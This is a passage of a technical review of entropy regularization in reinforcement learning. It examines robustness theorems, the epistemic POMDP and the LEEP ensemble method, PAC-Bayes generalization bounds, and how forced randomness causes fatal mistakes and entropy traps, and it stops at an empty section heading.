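The published inequality omits the −ε term, but a simple case shows that the term is necessary. Suppose a task has one state, one step and two actions that each give a reward of 1, and the agent chooses each action with equal probability. The dynamics cannot change, so the return is 1, but the published bound is 2. The budget ε must be at least ln 2 for the set to include the unchanged dynamics, and subtracting ln 2 from the logarithm of the bound gives the correct value, 1. Ashlag and colleagues' corresponding theorem for state entropy does subtract the budget.

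This theorem also doesn't cover the reward that the agent trained on. If developers train on r in a deterministic environment, the guarantee applies to exp(T × r), the reward whose pessimistic version is r. With T = 100 steps, an action whose training reward is 0.1 higher than another's has a reward about 22,000 times as large under exp(T × r). Good worst-case performance on exp(T × r) is therefore weak evidence of good worst-case performance on r.

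Lemma 4.3 shows that, for discrete actions, the robust set's budget ε is at least the policy entropy summed over the episode. An average of 0.5 nats over 100 steps would give a budget of at least 50. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that an entropy constraint sets a lower limit on the size of the robust set, and that developers can enlarge the set by raising the temperature.

A larger budget doesn't always give a useful guarantee, however. In a deterministic game with 15 actions and 100 steps, even unchanged dynamics use ln 15 nats of the budget per step, or 271 nats in total, and no alteration uses less. For a policy with 1 nat of entropy per step, the lemma's lower limit gives a budget of 100 nats, which leaves the robust set empty. At a budget of 271 nats, the set contains the unchanged dynamics, but the bound includes a factor of e⁻¹⁷¹, so the guaranteed return is practically zero.

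Training on the pessimistic reward avoids this problem by making the agent almost random. If rewards in this game range from 1 to 10, the reward part of the objective varies by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 over the episode, while the entropy part can reach 271. The best policy must therefore have an average entropy of at least 2.68 nats, out of a maximum of 2.71. For long deterministic tasks at a temperature of 1, the theorem's guarantee is meaningful mainly for agents that hardly pursue the reward.

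The theorem is easier to interpret when the dynamics are noisy. In one example, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The adversary may shift the next state by β if it also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to √2. This uses 5.65 + β²/2 nats of its budget, mostly for the added noise, since a shift of 2 adds only 2 nats. Leaving the variance unchanged would require an infinite budget. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of perturbations differs from those normally used in robust control, and that the method may not be robust to the usual ones.

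### Tests on simulated robots

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments support a simpler explanation, that an agent trained with an entropy bonus learns several ways to do a task, and some of them still work after the environment changes. In one test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. Eysenbach and Levine then placed three blocks, each 3 centimeters wide, between the puck's starting point and the goal. The agent trained at a temperature of 0.01 often pushed the puck around the blocks, while an agent trained with the same code at 0.00001 took the same route every time and almost always hit them.

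In a peg-insertion task, a search algorithm found the worst displacement of the hole for each trained agent. Both the maximum-entropy agent and the standard one succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy agent solved the task, and at larger displacements neither did. Of the dynamics tests, this one is closest to the theorem, because the search chose each displacement adversarially, based on the agent's behavior.

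Another experiment varied the masses of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Agents with a large temperature did at least as well as two robustness methods that train the agent against an opponent that interferes with its actions. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 30 episodes per run. Giving those two methods larger networks or more exploration mostly did not help, but one modified version performed best on Hopper at large masses.

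In another version of the pushing task, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents at several temperatures and tested them by moving the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with larger disturbances. A small entropy bonus, like those developers add to help exploration, may therefore provide little robustness.

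Where an agent acts randomly also matters. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past costly regions and more randomly once clear of them. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. A standard agent with the same amount of noise added everywhere could also get past the obstacle, but the noise made it stray into the costly regions.

The test of reward robustness is weaker evidence. On four simulated robots, only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst-case reward, r − ln π. But the average of −ln π is the policy entropy, so this score is expected return plus entropy, which only the maximum-entropy agents had trained to maximize.

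The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments on dynamics. The reported setups use the tasks' ordinary rewards instead of the pessimistic version, and a solid block makes some transitions impossible, which puts the changed dynamics outside the robust set. The agents' success with the blocks is still evidence that learning varied routes helps.

### Local and global changes

Policy entropy does not always produce varied routes. Ashlag and colleagues extended the theory to state entropy and compared the adversaries that each kind protects against. The adversary's reward depends on how likely the agent is to take an action in a given state for policy entropy, and on how often the agent visits the state for state entropy. They conclude that policy entropy guards against local changes and state entropy against global ones.

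Suppose two corridors, each ten steps long, lead to a goal. One agent picks a corridor by coin flip and then walks straight, so its policy entropy is 0.69 nats for the whole trip. If someone blocks one corridor, it still succeeds half the time. A second agent always enters the same corridor but varies its footing at random, with 0.69 nats of entropy at every step. Its total policy entropy is ten times as high, but it fails every time if its corridor is blocked.

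For state entropy, the exact result (Theorem 3.1) has the same form as before:

Worst-case return = expected return − α(ln S − H(d)) − ε

S is the number of states and H(d) is the state entropy. A second result (Theorem 3.2) describes the effect of the temperature α. As α approaches zero, the adversary can lower the reward in any state by at most ε. As α grows without limit, only the average reduction across states must stay below ε, so the adversary can concentrate a large loss in one state. Ashlag and colleagues expect policy entropy to behave similarly.

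Their Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on return when the dynamics change. The robust set is defined by how much a change alters the agent's visits to each state. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves this set unchanged and loosens the bound. They do not claim the bound is tight, and they note that policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

Those experiments used an empty 8-by-8 grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained with no entropy term, with policy entropy, and with both state and policy entropy. For each method, they chose the largest temperature that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents per method and tested each for 200 episodes on three kinds of change:

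- **A large wall in a random place.** State entropy did clearly better than policy entropy or no entropy.
- **Seven scattered obstacles.** Both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.
- **A goal in a random place.** Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more.

Agents trained with state entropy also did much better when a wall blocked the usual route in the puck-pushing task. Higher temperatures improved their success up to a point, then the gains leveled off. To check whether policy entropy was responsible, Ashlag and colleagues took agents trained with both kinds of entropy and continued training them with state entropy alone. Policy entropy fell sharply, but the agents stayed about as robust as before. A minimum on policy entropy therefore constrains a quantity that mattered little to robustness in this task.

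State entropy is harder to use in practice because estimating it takes many episodes. The error of a standard estimate shrinks with the number of episodes n as n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the state, compared with n^(−1/2) for policy entropy. With four dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes for state entropy, compared with four times as many for policy entropy. If the estimate uses only one episode, the agent can score well by always taking the same long detour through many states. In the pushing task, estimates based on few episodes made state entropy less robust than policy entropy, but performance on the original task hardly changed, so testing only on that task would have missed the problem.

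### What entropy cannot guarantee

Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no entropy term can exactly solve a robust problem over dynamics (their Theorem 4.1). The proof uses a task in which every state and action pays the same reward. Changing the dynamics cannot affect the return, so the worst case equals the normal case and the correct penalty is zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics does not change with the reward, so it must be zero in every other task too. The result covers policy entropy, state entropy and their combination.

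The proof rules out an exact match but not lower bounds. A penalty that takes the reward into account can do better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that adding a term based on the agent's value estimates extends robustness to errors in the dynamics. It says ordinary entropy requires no extra implementation work for anyone already using soft actor-critic, but has the drawback that a single setting, the temperature, fixes the degree of robustness.

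Theorem 4.2 shows that entropy can do unlimited harm to a risk-averse developer, who cares about the average return in the worst few percent of episodes. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10. Another gives 20 with probability 99% and −990 with probability 1%, for an average of 9.9. An agent that maximizes expected reward always takes the safe action. At a temperature of 1, the maximum-entropy agent takes the risky action 47.5% of the time, because the averages are so close. Its expected reward is 9.95, only slightly below the first agent's 10, but its average over the worst 1% of episodes is −465, compared with 10 for the first agent.

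The harm can be made arbitrarily large by increasing the rare loss and raising the usual payoff slightly to compensate. This does not contradict the robustness theorems, which concern an adversary who changes the average rewards, whereas the risk here comes from chance within an unchanged task. The entropy term does not depend on how widely an action's outcomes vary.

### From the robust set to new levels

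Both theorems compare two versions of the same environment, with the same states and the same policy in each state. Some differences between game levels fit this description, such as a prize worth slightly less or a floor that is a little more slippery. If every transition that was possible in training remains possible, a large enough budget will cover the change in dynamics.

Larger changes to the reward fall outside the robust set. In a game with 15 actions, 100 steps, a temperature of 0.01 and an average policy entropy of 1 nat, no reward in the set can lower the agent's return by more than 100 × 0.01 × 1.71 = 1.7 if the adversary has no extra budget. If the designers move a coin worth 10 and the agent then usually misses it, the agent loses more than 1.7, so the new reward is outside the set. A large enough increase in the adversary's budget would include the new reward, but it would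 lower the guaranteed return by the amount of the increase.

New layouts fall outside the set for a more basic reason. A wall across a path that was open in training makes a transition impossible, which counts as an infinitely large change under the theorem. A new level also begins in a state the agent has never seen, and the theorem's adversary can change what follows an action but not the starting state. Even if we treat all levels as one large environment, training provides no direct evidence of how the agent will act in the unseen parts. Its neural network might give nearly all the probability to a bad action there, however random its choices were in training.

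The entropy theorems also don't cover changes in appearance, because they hold the policy in each state fixed. If a level has a different background but the same layout, the rewards and dynamics are unchanged, but the agent may act differently. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) models this kind of change with an adversary who alters the agent's observations while the environment continues to follow the true state. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) calls robustness to altered inputs "orthogonal" to uncertainty about dynamics.

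Brekelmans and colleagues use "zero-shot" generalization to mean the worst-case guarantee within the robust set, not average performance on new levels. The bandit shows why this distinction matters even when every new level lies inside the set. Suppose that on some levels, which the agent cannot tell from the rest, the arms give rewards of 1.40 and 2.73 instead of 2 and 1, a change within the adversary's limit. On these altered levels, the maximum-entropy policy earns 1.76 and the policy that always plays the first arm earns 1.40, so randomizing gains 0.36. On the unaltered levels, randomizing loses 0.27. The random policy therefore has the better average only if more than 43% of levels are altered, and the theorems don't specify how common such levels are.

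## When uncertainty about new levels calls for randomness

The robustness theorems give a worst-case guarantee, but average return on new levels depends on how likely each kind of level is. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) account for that likelihood in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They argue that an agent trained on few levels should treat a new level as a partly hidden task, even when the agent can see everything in it. Acting randomly can increase average return in such tasks.

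### The epistemic POMDP

Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so ordinary training favors the map. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% correctly, peeking is better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

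The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues model this lack of knowledge as hidden information. The standard model of a task with a visible state is a Markov decision process (MDP). If part of the state is hidden, the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. An epistemic POMDP is one in which the agent's own ignorance hides the state. It works as follows:

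1. The training levels turn a prior over possible environments into a posterior, P(M|D). Each environment M specifies how every level works, including those the agent has never seen.
2. At the start of each episode, chance picks one environment from the posterior.
3. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends. It sees the states but not which environment it is in.

If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return on new levels equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP:

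Expected test return of π = average of π's return in M, over M drawn from P(M|D)

The best policy for the POMDP therefore generalizes as well as the training evidence allows. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls this framework ambiguity-neutral, meaning that it weights each environment by its probability and gives no extra weight to the most damaging one.

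### Repeated guessing and the square-root rule

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task where an agent must label a photo of a piece of clothing. Each wrong guess earns a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right or has used 20 steps. They trained a standard deterministic agent on 10,000 images. When it mislabeled a test image, it repeated the same wrong label until the steps ran out. One modified agent guessed at random after its first mistake, and another worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both modified agents did better than the standard one on test images.

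For an agent that cannot remember its failed guesses, the best policy has a simple formula. Suppose the agent believes that label y is correct with probability p(y), and it guesses y with probability π(y) each time. If y is correct, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. The problem is therefore:

minimize Σ p(y)/π(y) subject to Σ π(y) = 1

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another cannot help, so p(y)/π(y)² must be the same for every label. This gives the square-root rule:

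π(y) = √p(y) / Σ √p(y′)

If the agent gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, the square roots of those probabilities are in a ratio of three to one, so the agent should guess the more likely label 75% of the time and the other 25%. It then needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 guesses on average.

| Strategy | Chance of guessing the likelier label | Expected guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | 100% | 1 in 90% of cases; never succeeds in the other 10% |
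| Guess in proportion to belief | 90% | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 75% | 1.6 |
| Guess uniformly | 50% | 2 |
| Remember failed guesses | 100%, then switch | 1.1 |

Guessing in proportion to belief is no better than guessing uniformly, because the agent needs ten guesses on average when the less likely label is correct. Remembering earlier guesses helps the agent more than any choice of guessing probabilities.

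The best mix has 0.56 nats of entropy at this level of confidence. If the agent were 99.9% sure of one label, it would guess that label 97% of the time under the same rule, and the entropy would fall to 0.14 nats. An agent that is certain and correct should not randomize at all.

The rule also assumes unlimited attempts. Ghosh and colleagues' formula for discounted rewards covers the case where the agent gets another attempt with probability γ after each wrong guess. With beliefs of 90% and 10% and only one attempt (γ = 0), the agent should always guess the likelier label, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the 75–25 mix. For the same beliefs, randomizing helps only if γ exceeds 1 − √(0.1/0.9), or two-thirds. At γ = 0.9, the best mix is about 81–19, which raises the chance of eventual success from 90% to 95%.

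### Memory, randomness and their limits

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the best policy in an epistemic POMDP usually depends on memory, because what has happened so far in an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. They also conclude that if the agent has no memory, the best policy is usually random, and that a policy whose randomness ignores what the agent is uncertain about can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

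Uncertainty about new levels usually calls for randomness, but not always. In one example, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or choose between two switches. In one environment, the first switch gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2. In the other environment, these rewards are swapped. The two environments are equally likely, so each switch gives an average reward of −0.5. Without memory, the best policy is to stay put every time, although this is not the best action in either environment. An entropy minimum would force the agent to use the switches some of the time, which would lower its average reward. An agent with memory could try one switch, see the result and use the better switch from then on.

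Policies that are almost certainly optimal can also fail. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of environments and −199 per step in the rest. Always taking it is the best policy in 99% of environments, but it loses 1 per step on average. Choosing between that action and doing nothing with equal probability loses half as much. Randomness helps here only because the agent takes the action less often, and doing nothing would be better still.

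The proof about misplaced randomness uses a branching maze. At every level the agent turns left or right, and if it ends anywhere but the goal, it returns to the start. The goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first turn, then keeps going in the same direction. It succeeds on half its attempts, however deep the maze is. A deterministic agent that always heads to one side reaches the goal on its first attempt if the goal is there, and otherwise never reaches it.

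Suppose an entropy minimum in every state makes the agent take the wrong turn 10% of the time at each turn after the first. In a maze with ten turns, its chance of success falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%, so it needs about five attempts instead of two. With 50 turns, it needs about 350. The best policy for the ten-turn maze has 0.69 nats of entropy at the first turn and none at the others, an average of 0.07 nats. Requiring an average of at least 0.07 nats would permit this policy, but also many useless ones with the same average.

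### When an entropy bonus is the right answer

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces exactly the right randomness for one class of problems. Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that repeats a task until it achieves a hidden goal, like a doctor who tries treatments until one cures the patient. The square-root rule applies because the agent's objective is to minimize the expected number of attempts.

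At a temperature of 1, maximum-entropy probabilities are proportional to exp(r(a)). The square root of p(a) equals exp(½ ln p(a)), so the two policies coincide if the reward is:

r(a) = ½ ln p(a)

For beliefs of 90% and 10%, these rewards are −0.05 and −1.15. The equation can also convert rewards back into beliefs. For example, the 73–27 policy from the two-armed bandit is also the best memoryless policy for an agent that can keep trying and is 88% sure the first arm is the hidden goal.

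Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to longer tasks in which the agent must reach a hidden final state, as long as some policy can reach the possible goals with the required probabilities. They acknowledge that the general proof does not explain how to obtain the right reward. That reward must encode the agent's beliefs about the level it faces, but a game's reward for collecting a coin on a training level contains no information about how well the agent understands new levels. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an ordinary entropy bonus to match the agent's uncertainty.

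### LEEP, an ensemble that responds to disagreement

Computing the posterior over video-game environments is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies on different samples of the training levels:

1. Draw four overlapping sets of levels by sampling with replacement from the training levels. Each set stands in for one environment that the agent might face.
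2. Train a separate policy on each set with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and an entropy bonus.
3. Form a combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. Throughout training, add a KL penalty that discourages each policy from departing from the combined one.

The agent then plays the new levels using the combined policy. If all four policies assign all their probability to going left, the agent goes left. If three do so and the fourth assigns all its probability to going right, the agent chooses each direction half the time. Averaging the policies would instead send it left 75% of the time, and applying the square-root rule to those averages would send it left 63% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues chose the more random method so that the agent would not neglect any action that at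 least one policy favored.

A lower bound on the combined policy's return motivates the KL penalty. Averaged over the sampled environments, that return is at least the average return of the separate policies minus a term that grows with their distance from the combined policy. Four policies that each earn high returns could therefore combine into a poor one if they differ too much.

LEEP was tested against PPO on four ProcGen games (Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball) where earlier work had found large generalization gaps. Both methods trained on 200 easy-mode levels, and results were averaged over five random seeds. LEEP earned clearly higher test returns on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between seeds. LEEP's training returns were equal to or higher than PPO's, so its smaller generalization gap did not come from worse performance in training.

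The difference was starker with only 50 Maze training levels. PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- **No KL penalty.** A mixture of independently trained policies beat PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP.
- **Averaging.** Replacing the highest probability with the average lowered test return.
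- **Distral.** This method for learning several tasks at once has a similar structure. It sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve generalization as LEEP did.

The PPO baseline already had an entropy bonus, so LEEP improved on PPO with ordinary entropy regularization. But none of these tests moved the randomness to different situations while holding its total amount fixed, so the results fit the theory that it matters where the policy is random but don't isolate this as the cause. LEEP also trains four networks, and Ghosh and colleagues describe this small ensemble as a crude approximation to the epistemic POMDP. A later method, ExpGen, explores when the members of its ensemble disagree.

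### Randomness over whole policies

Another theory gives numerical guarantees for new environments, but it concerns randomness in the choice of policy. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapted it from supervised learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of training environments.

Developers start with a distribution P₀ over policies, which they choose before seeing any training environments. After training on N environments, they choose a new distribution P. The agent draws one policy from P and uses it throughout the new environment. If costs range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

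Expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from P₀, which need not reflect anyone's real beliefs. The bound requires new environments to come from the same source as the training environments, as held-out levels do.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated ground robot steering among 20 to 40 cylinders. They chose 50 possible steering policies, gave them equal probability in P₀ and optimized P to minimize the bound. They then used 100,000 new environments to estimate the true success rate.

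| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Training in more environments raised the guaranteed success rate but hardly changed the true one. The method also worked on a physical drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the drone had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% and avoided every obstacle in 18 of 20 trials.

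When P₀ is uniform over 50 policies, the KL(P‖P₀) term in this bound equals ln 50 minus the entropy of P, so spreading probability over more policies tightens the guarantee. With 100 training environments and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.24 if P contains a single policy and 0.195 if P is uniform over all 50. Spreading the probability evenly is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the average training cost by less than 0.045. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 0.013.

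This entropy comes from choosing a policy at random, whereas policy entropy measures the randomness of each action. A robot approaching a cylinder could choose with equal probability between a policy that always passes on the left and one that always passes on the right. Either would take it safely past, but if the robot chose left or right afresh at every step, it could waver and hit the cylinder. Randomizing individual actions doesn't reduce KL(P‖P₀), so a minimum on policy entropy affects the bound only through the training cost, which it is likely to raise.

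The agent can also solve the branching maze by drawing a whole policy at random, if it draws again after each failure. When it flips a coin to choose between "always left" and "always right", it reaches the goal in two attempts on average, at any depth. If it draws only once, it may repeat the same failure forever.

According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such bounds help most when there are many possible policies but the good ones lie close together. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin et al., 2025) derives a newer bound that accounts for the correlation between successive steps of an episode. An algorithm that optimizes this bound performed about as well as soft actor-critic on four simulated robots. The guarantee covers new episodes in the same environment but not unseen levels.

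### A guarantee for randomness over actions

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) contains the closest thing to a generalization theorem for an entropy bonus. Its regularizer penalizes the length (L2 norm) of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest when all actions are equally likely. The agents can use memory, and the result applies to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

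The proof is based on how much the best policy changes when one training task is removed. Without a penalty, removing a single task can change which action the agent takes. With a penalty of weight λ and N training tasks, removing one worsens performance on any task by at most κ/(λN), where κ depends on the problem. When this bound is small, the policy cannot have memorized much about any single training task.

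The penalty also pulls the agent away from the best actions, which adds at most 2λT to the bound over T steps. More randomness therefore reduces overfitting but adds a bias that grows with λ. As N increases, the best λ shrinks toward zero, so the case for randomness is strongest when there are few training levels.

The bound is too loose to guide the choice of an entropy minimum. In a task with 100 steps, 15 actions and a cost of at most 1 per step, the agent can lose at most 100. Even if κ takes its most favorable value, the bound falls below 100 only with more than about 20 billion training tasks (at 99% confidence). κ can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, because different tasks may lead the agent through very different histories. The theorem supports the direction of the effect for a penalty that resembles entropy, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect on 200 game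 levels.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the epistemic POMDP mainly to agents that learn from what happens during an episode. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies it to planning from a fixed dataset, where gaps in the data create the uncertainty. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an agent as exploring when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action, whereas an entropy minimum applies regardless of either.

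*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to language models that solve math problems. The method samples several candidate answers and treats each as a hypothesis about the correct one. During training, it lowers the weight of hypotheses that conflict with the rewards the model has received, which teaches the model when to abandon an approach.

An agent that adapts to feedback can provably do exponentially better than one that follows a fixed policy. In a tree of depth d where each leaf is equally likely to be the answer, no policy that ignores feedback has an expected success probability above 1/2^(d−1), which is 1 in 512 at a depth of ten. An agent that rules out each wrong answer it reaches always succeeds eventually. *ECHO* (2026) proves a similar result for language agents, with the same formula. Both results depend on informative feedback, but a model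 answering a new math question usually receives no reward along the way, so it has to judge its own progress.

In experiments with three language models, Zhang and colleagues' method outperformed standard reinforcement learning on several math benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a widely used training method. Performance did not correlate strongly with how often a model reconsidered its earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to more efficient exploration. That explanation fits the branching maze, in which the choice of where to explore matters more than the amount of exploration.

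### What this implies for an entropy minimum

The guessing task shows how the gains and losses from a uniform entropy minimum add up. Suppose an agent without memory has 20 attempts per image. It is certain and correct about some images, and splits its belief 90–10 on the rest. A minimum of 0.56 nats in every state forces it to use the 75–25 mix on every image.

| Type of image | Average guesses, deterministic agent | Average guesses, with the minimum |
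|---|---|---|
| Agent certain and correct | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Agent 90% sure | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The minimum saves 1.3 guesses on each image the agent is uncertain about and adds 0.33 on each image it is certain about, so it lowers the average number of guesses only if the agent is uncertain about more than 20% of images. On the training images, where the agent knows every label, the minimum can only raise the average.

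A minimum on average entropy doesn't necessarily solve this. It lets the agent save its randomness for the images it finds difficult, but the agent learns where to be random from the training levels. On those levels, randomness reduces reward least where the choice of action hardly matters, which may not be where the agent will be wrong on a new level.

A uniform entropy minimum therefore helps to the extent that it adds randomness where the agent is uncertain and the agent can try again after a mistake. Both are true when an agent is stuck in a maze, repeating a failed move. The agent can't try again if a single wrong action ends the episode, and randomness matters less if the agent has enough memory to try something else after a move fails.

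## When forced randomness does harm

In the guessing task, a forced mistake wasted only part of a guess, because the agent could try again. In many other tasks, a mistake ends the episode or leaves the agent in a position it cannot recover from. In those tasks, an entropy constraint can do serious harm even if the agent has learned exactly which actions to take.

### Forced mistakes

Suppose a game has 15 actions and only one of them is safe in a certain state. Under an entropy minimum, the agent must give the other 14 some probability. It errs least by spreading that probability evenly, because an even spread produces the most entropy for a given chance of error. If x is the total probability of an unsafe action, the policy entropy is:

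H = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + x ln 14

An entropy of 0.5 nats requires x = 0.082, so the agent takes an unsafe action 8.2% of the time. If it has to pass through 50 such states in a row, it survives with probability 0.918⁵⁰, or about 1.4%.

| Minimum in every state | Chance of an unsafe action per state | Chance of surviving 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 nats | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 53% |
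| 0.25 nats | 3.6% | 16% |
| 0.5 nats | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 nat | 19.3% | 0.002% |

Raising the penalty for failure makes fatal actions rarer if the temperature is fixed, but not if the policy must keep a minimum entropy in every state, because the temperature then rises with the penalty.

A second safe action would remove the problem. The agent could choose each with equal probability, which gives 0.69 nats of entropy without any mistakes. The greedy rule would also prevent forced mistakes in deployment, but it removes the randomness and can fail badly, sometimes scoring below the random baseline.

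### Minimums on average entropy

An agent can avoid these mistakes if the minimum applies to its average entropy, as it does in the method Haarnoja and colleagues use. Suppose an episode has 500 steps, including the 50 dangerous ones, and two actions are equally good at each of the other 450. A minimum average of 0.5 nats per step requires 250 nats over the episode. The agent can get up to 450 × 0.693 ≈ 312 nats from the harmless steps, so it can act deterministically in all 50 dangerous states and survive.

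In general, the agent can meet an average minimum without making mistakes if:

f × ln k ≥ H_min

Let f be the fraction of steps at which randomness is harmless, and k the number of equally good actions at each of those steps. A policy can meet a minimum average entropy of 0.5 nats without harm only if f is at least 72% when k is 2, 36% when k is 4, and 18% when all 15 actions are equally good.

This calculation averages over the whole episode, but Haarnoja and colleagues' formal constraint applies separately at each time step. If every episode reaches the dangerous states at steps 200 to 249, there are no harmless states at those steps to average them with. Their practical algorithm does not treat time steps separately. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes the algorithm's update as averaging entropy over states in the replay buffer, a store of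 past experience. Some of those states may come from early exploration, so randomness in states that the finished agent rarely visits can count toward the minimum.

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead constrain the total entropy of a trajectory. They train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy, then adjust the temperature until the total matches a budget. On Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, their method averaged a return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm they built on. Allowing less randomness accounted for over a third of this gain, as lowering the older algorithm's entropy target raised its return to 11,455. Separating the two networks raised the return to 11,786, and the trajectory budget accounted for the rest.

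They set a small budget for Humanoid and for the two-legged Walker2d because random actions make these robots fall. But less entropy was not always better. As they reduced the Humanoid budget in three steps, the return rose from 11,382 to 12,118 and 12,542, then fell to 11,747. They attribute the drop to less exploration. Standard deviations over five runs ranged from 280 to 505, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

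Even a minimum on average entropy can be impossible to meet. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that the temperature then grows to infinity, for example when an agent is caught in a loop of states that offer few actions. In *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic* (2023), entropy targets from −2 to 0 worked acceptably on three simulated robots, but a target of 1 made training fail on all three. An action between −1 and 1 can have at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so no policy could have met that target if it applied to actions on that scale.

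### Entropy traps

An agent can also lose reward by avoiding states that require precision, even if it makes no mistakes. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a two-step problem. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

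An agent that maximizes reward goes to the good state, picks a number in the narrow window and earns 1. A maximum-entropy agent compares the states by their soft values, which count entropy as well as reward:

V(s) = α ln ∫ exp(r(a)/α) da

At a temperature of 1, ignoring discounting, these are:

Good state: ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

Bad state: ln(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

The agent therefore prefers the bad state, even though it would hit the window almost every time in the good one. Hitting the window limits its entropy to ln 0.2 = −1.61 nats, whereas in the bad state it can have ln 2 = 0.69 nats. (Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous.) At a temperature of 1, the extra 2.30 nats outweigh the 2 points of reward the agent gives up. Below a temperature of 2/2.30, or about 0.87, the agent prefers the good state.

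The exact maximum-entropy policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time and earns an average of −0.15. The soft actor-critic agent that Zhang and colleagues trained did worse, ending almost all its episodes with a reward of −1, because its policy could have only one peak, which settled in the half of the range that leads to the bad state. The greedy rule would not have helped, because the agent's most probable action also led there. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

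Narrower windows create traps at lower temperatures. If the window covered 1% of the range instead of 10%, the preference would reverse at a temperature of 0.43. If the agent had to set seven joints at once, each to within a tenth of its range, the preference would reverse at 0.12.

An entropy minimum can create the same trap. Soft actor-critic's default entropy target for a one-dimensional action is −1 nat. The table shows the highest average reward any agent can earn in this problem under that minimum.

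| Constraint | Best behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always go to the good state | 1 |
| At least −1 nat on average at each step | Go to the bad state 26% of the time | 0.47 |
| At least −1 nat in every state | Always go to the bad state | −1 |

If the policy's entropy had to meet the minimum in every state, the agent would miss the window 11.5% of the time in the good state and average −1.4 there, so the bad state would be the better choice. If only its average entropy has to meet the minimum, the agent can act precisely in the good state but must sometimes visit the bad one to make up the missing entropy. An average minimum protects an agent that already passes through states where randomness is harmless, but it can also give the agent a reason to seek out states where its actions don't matter.

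### How large the loss can be

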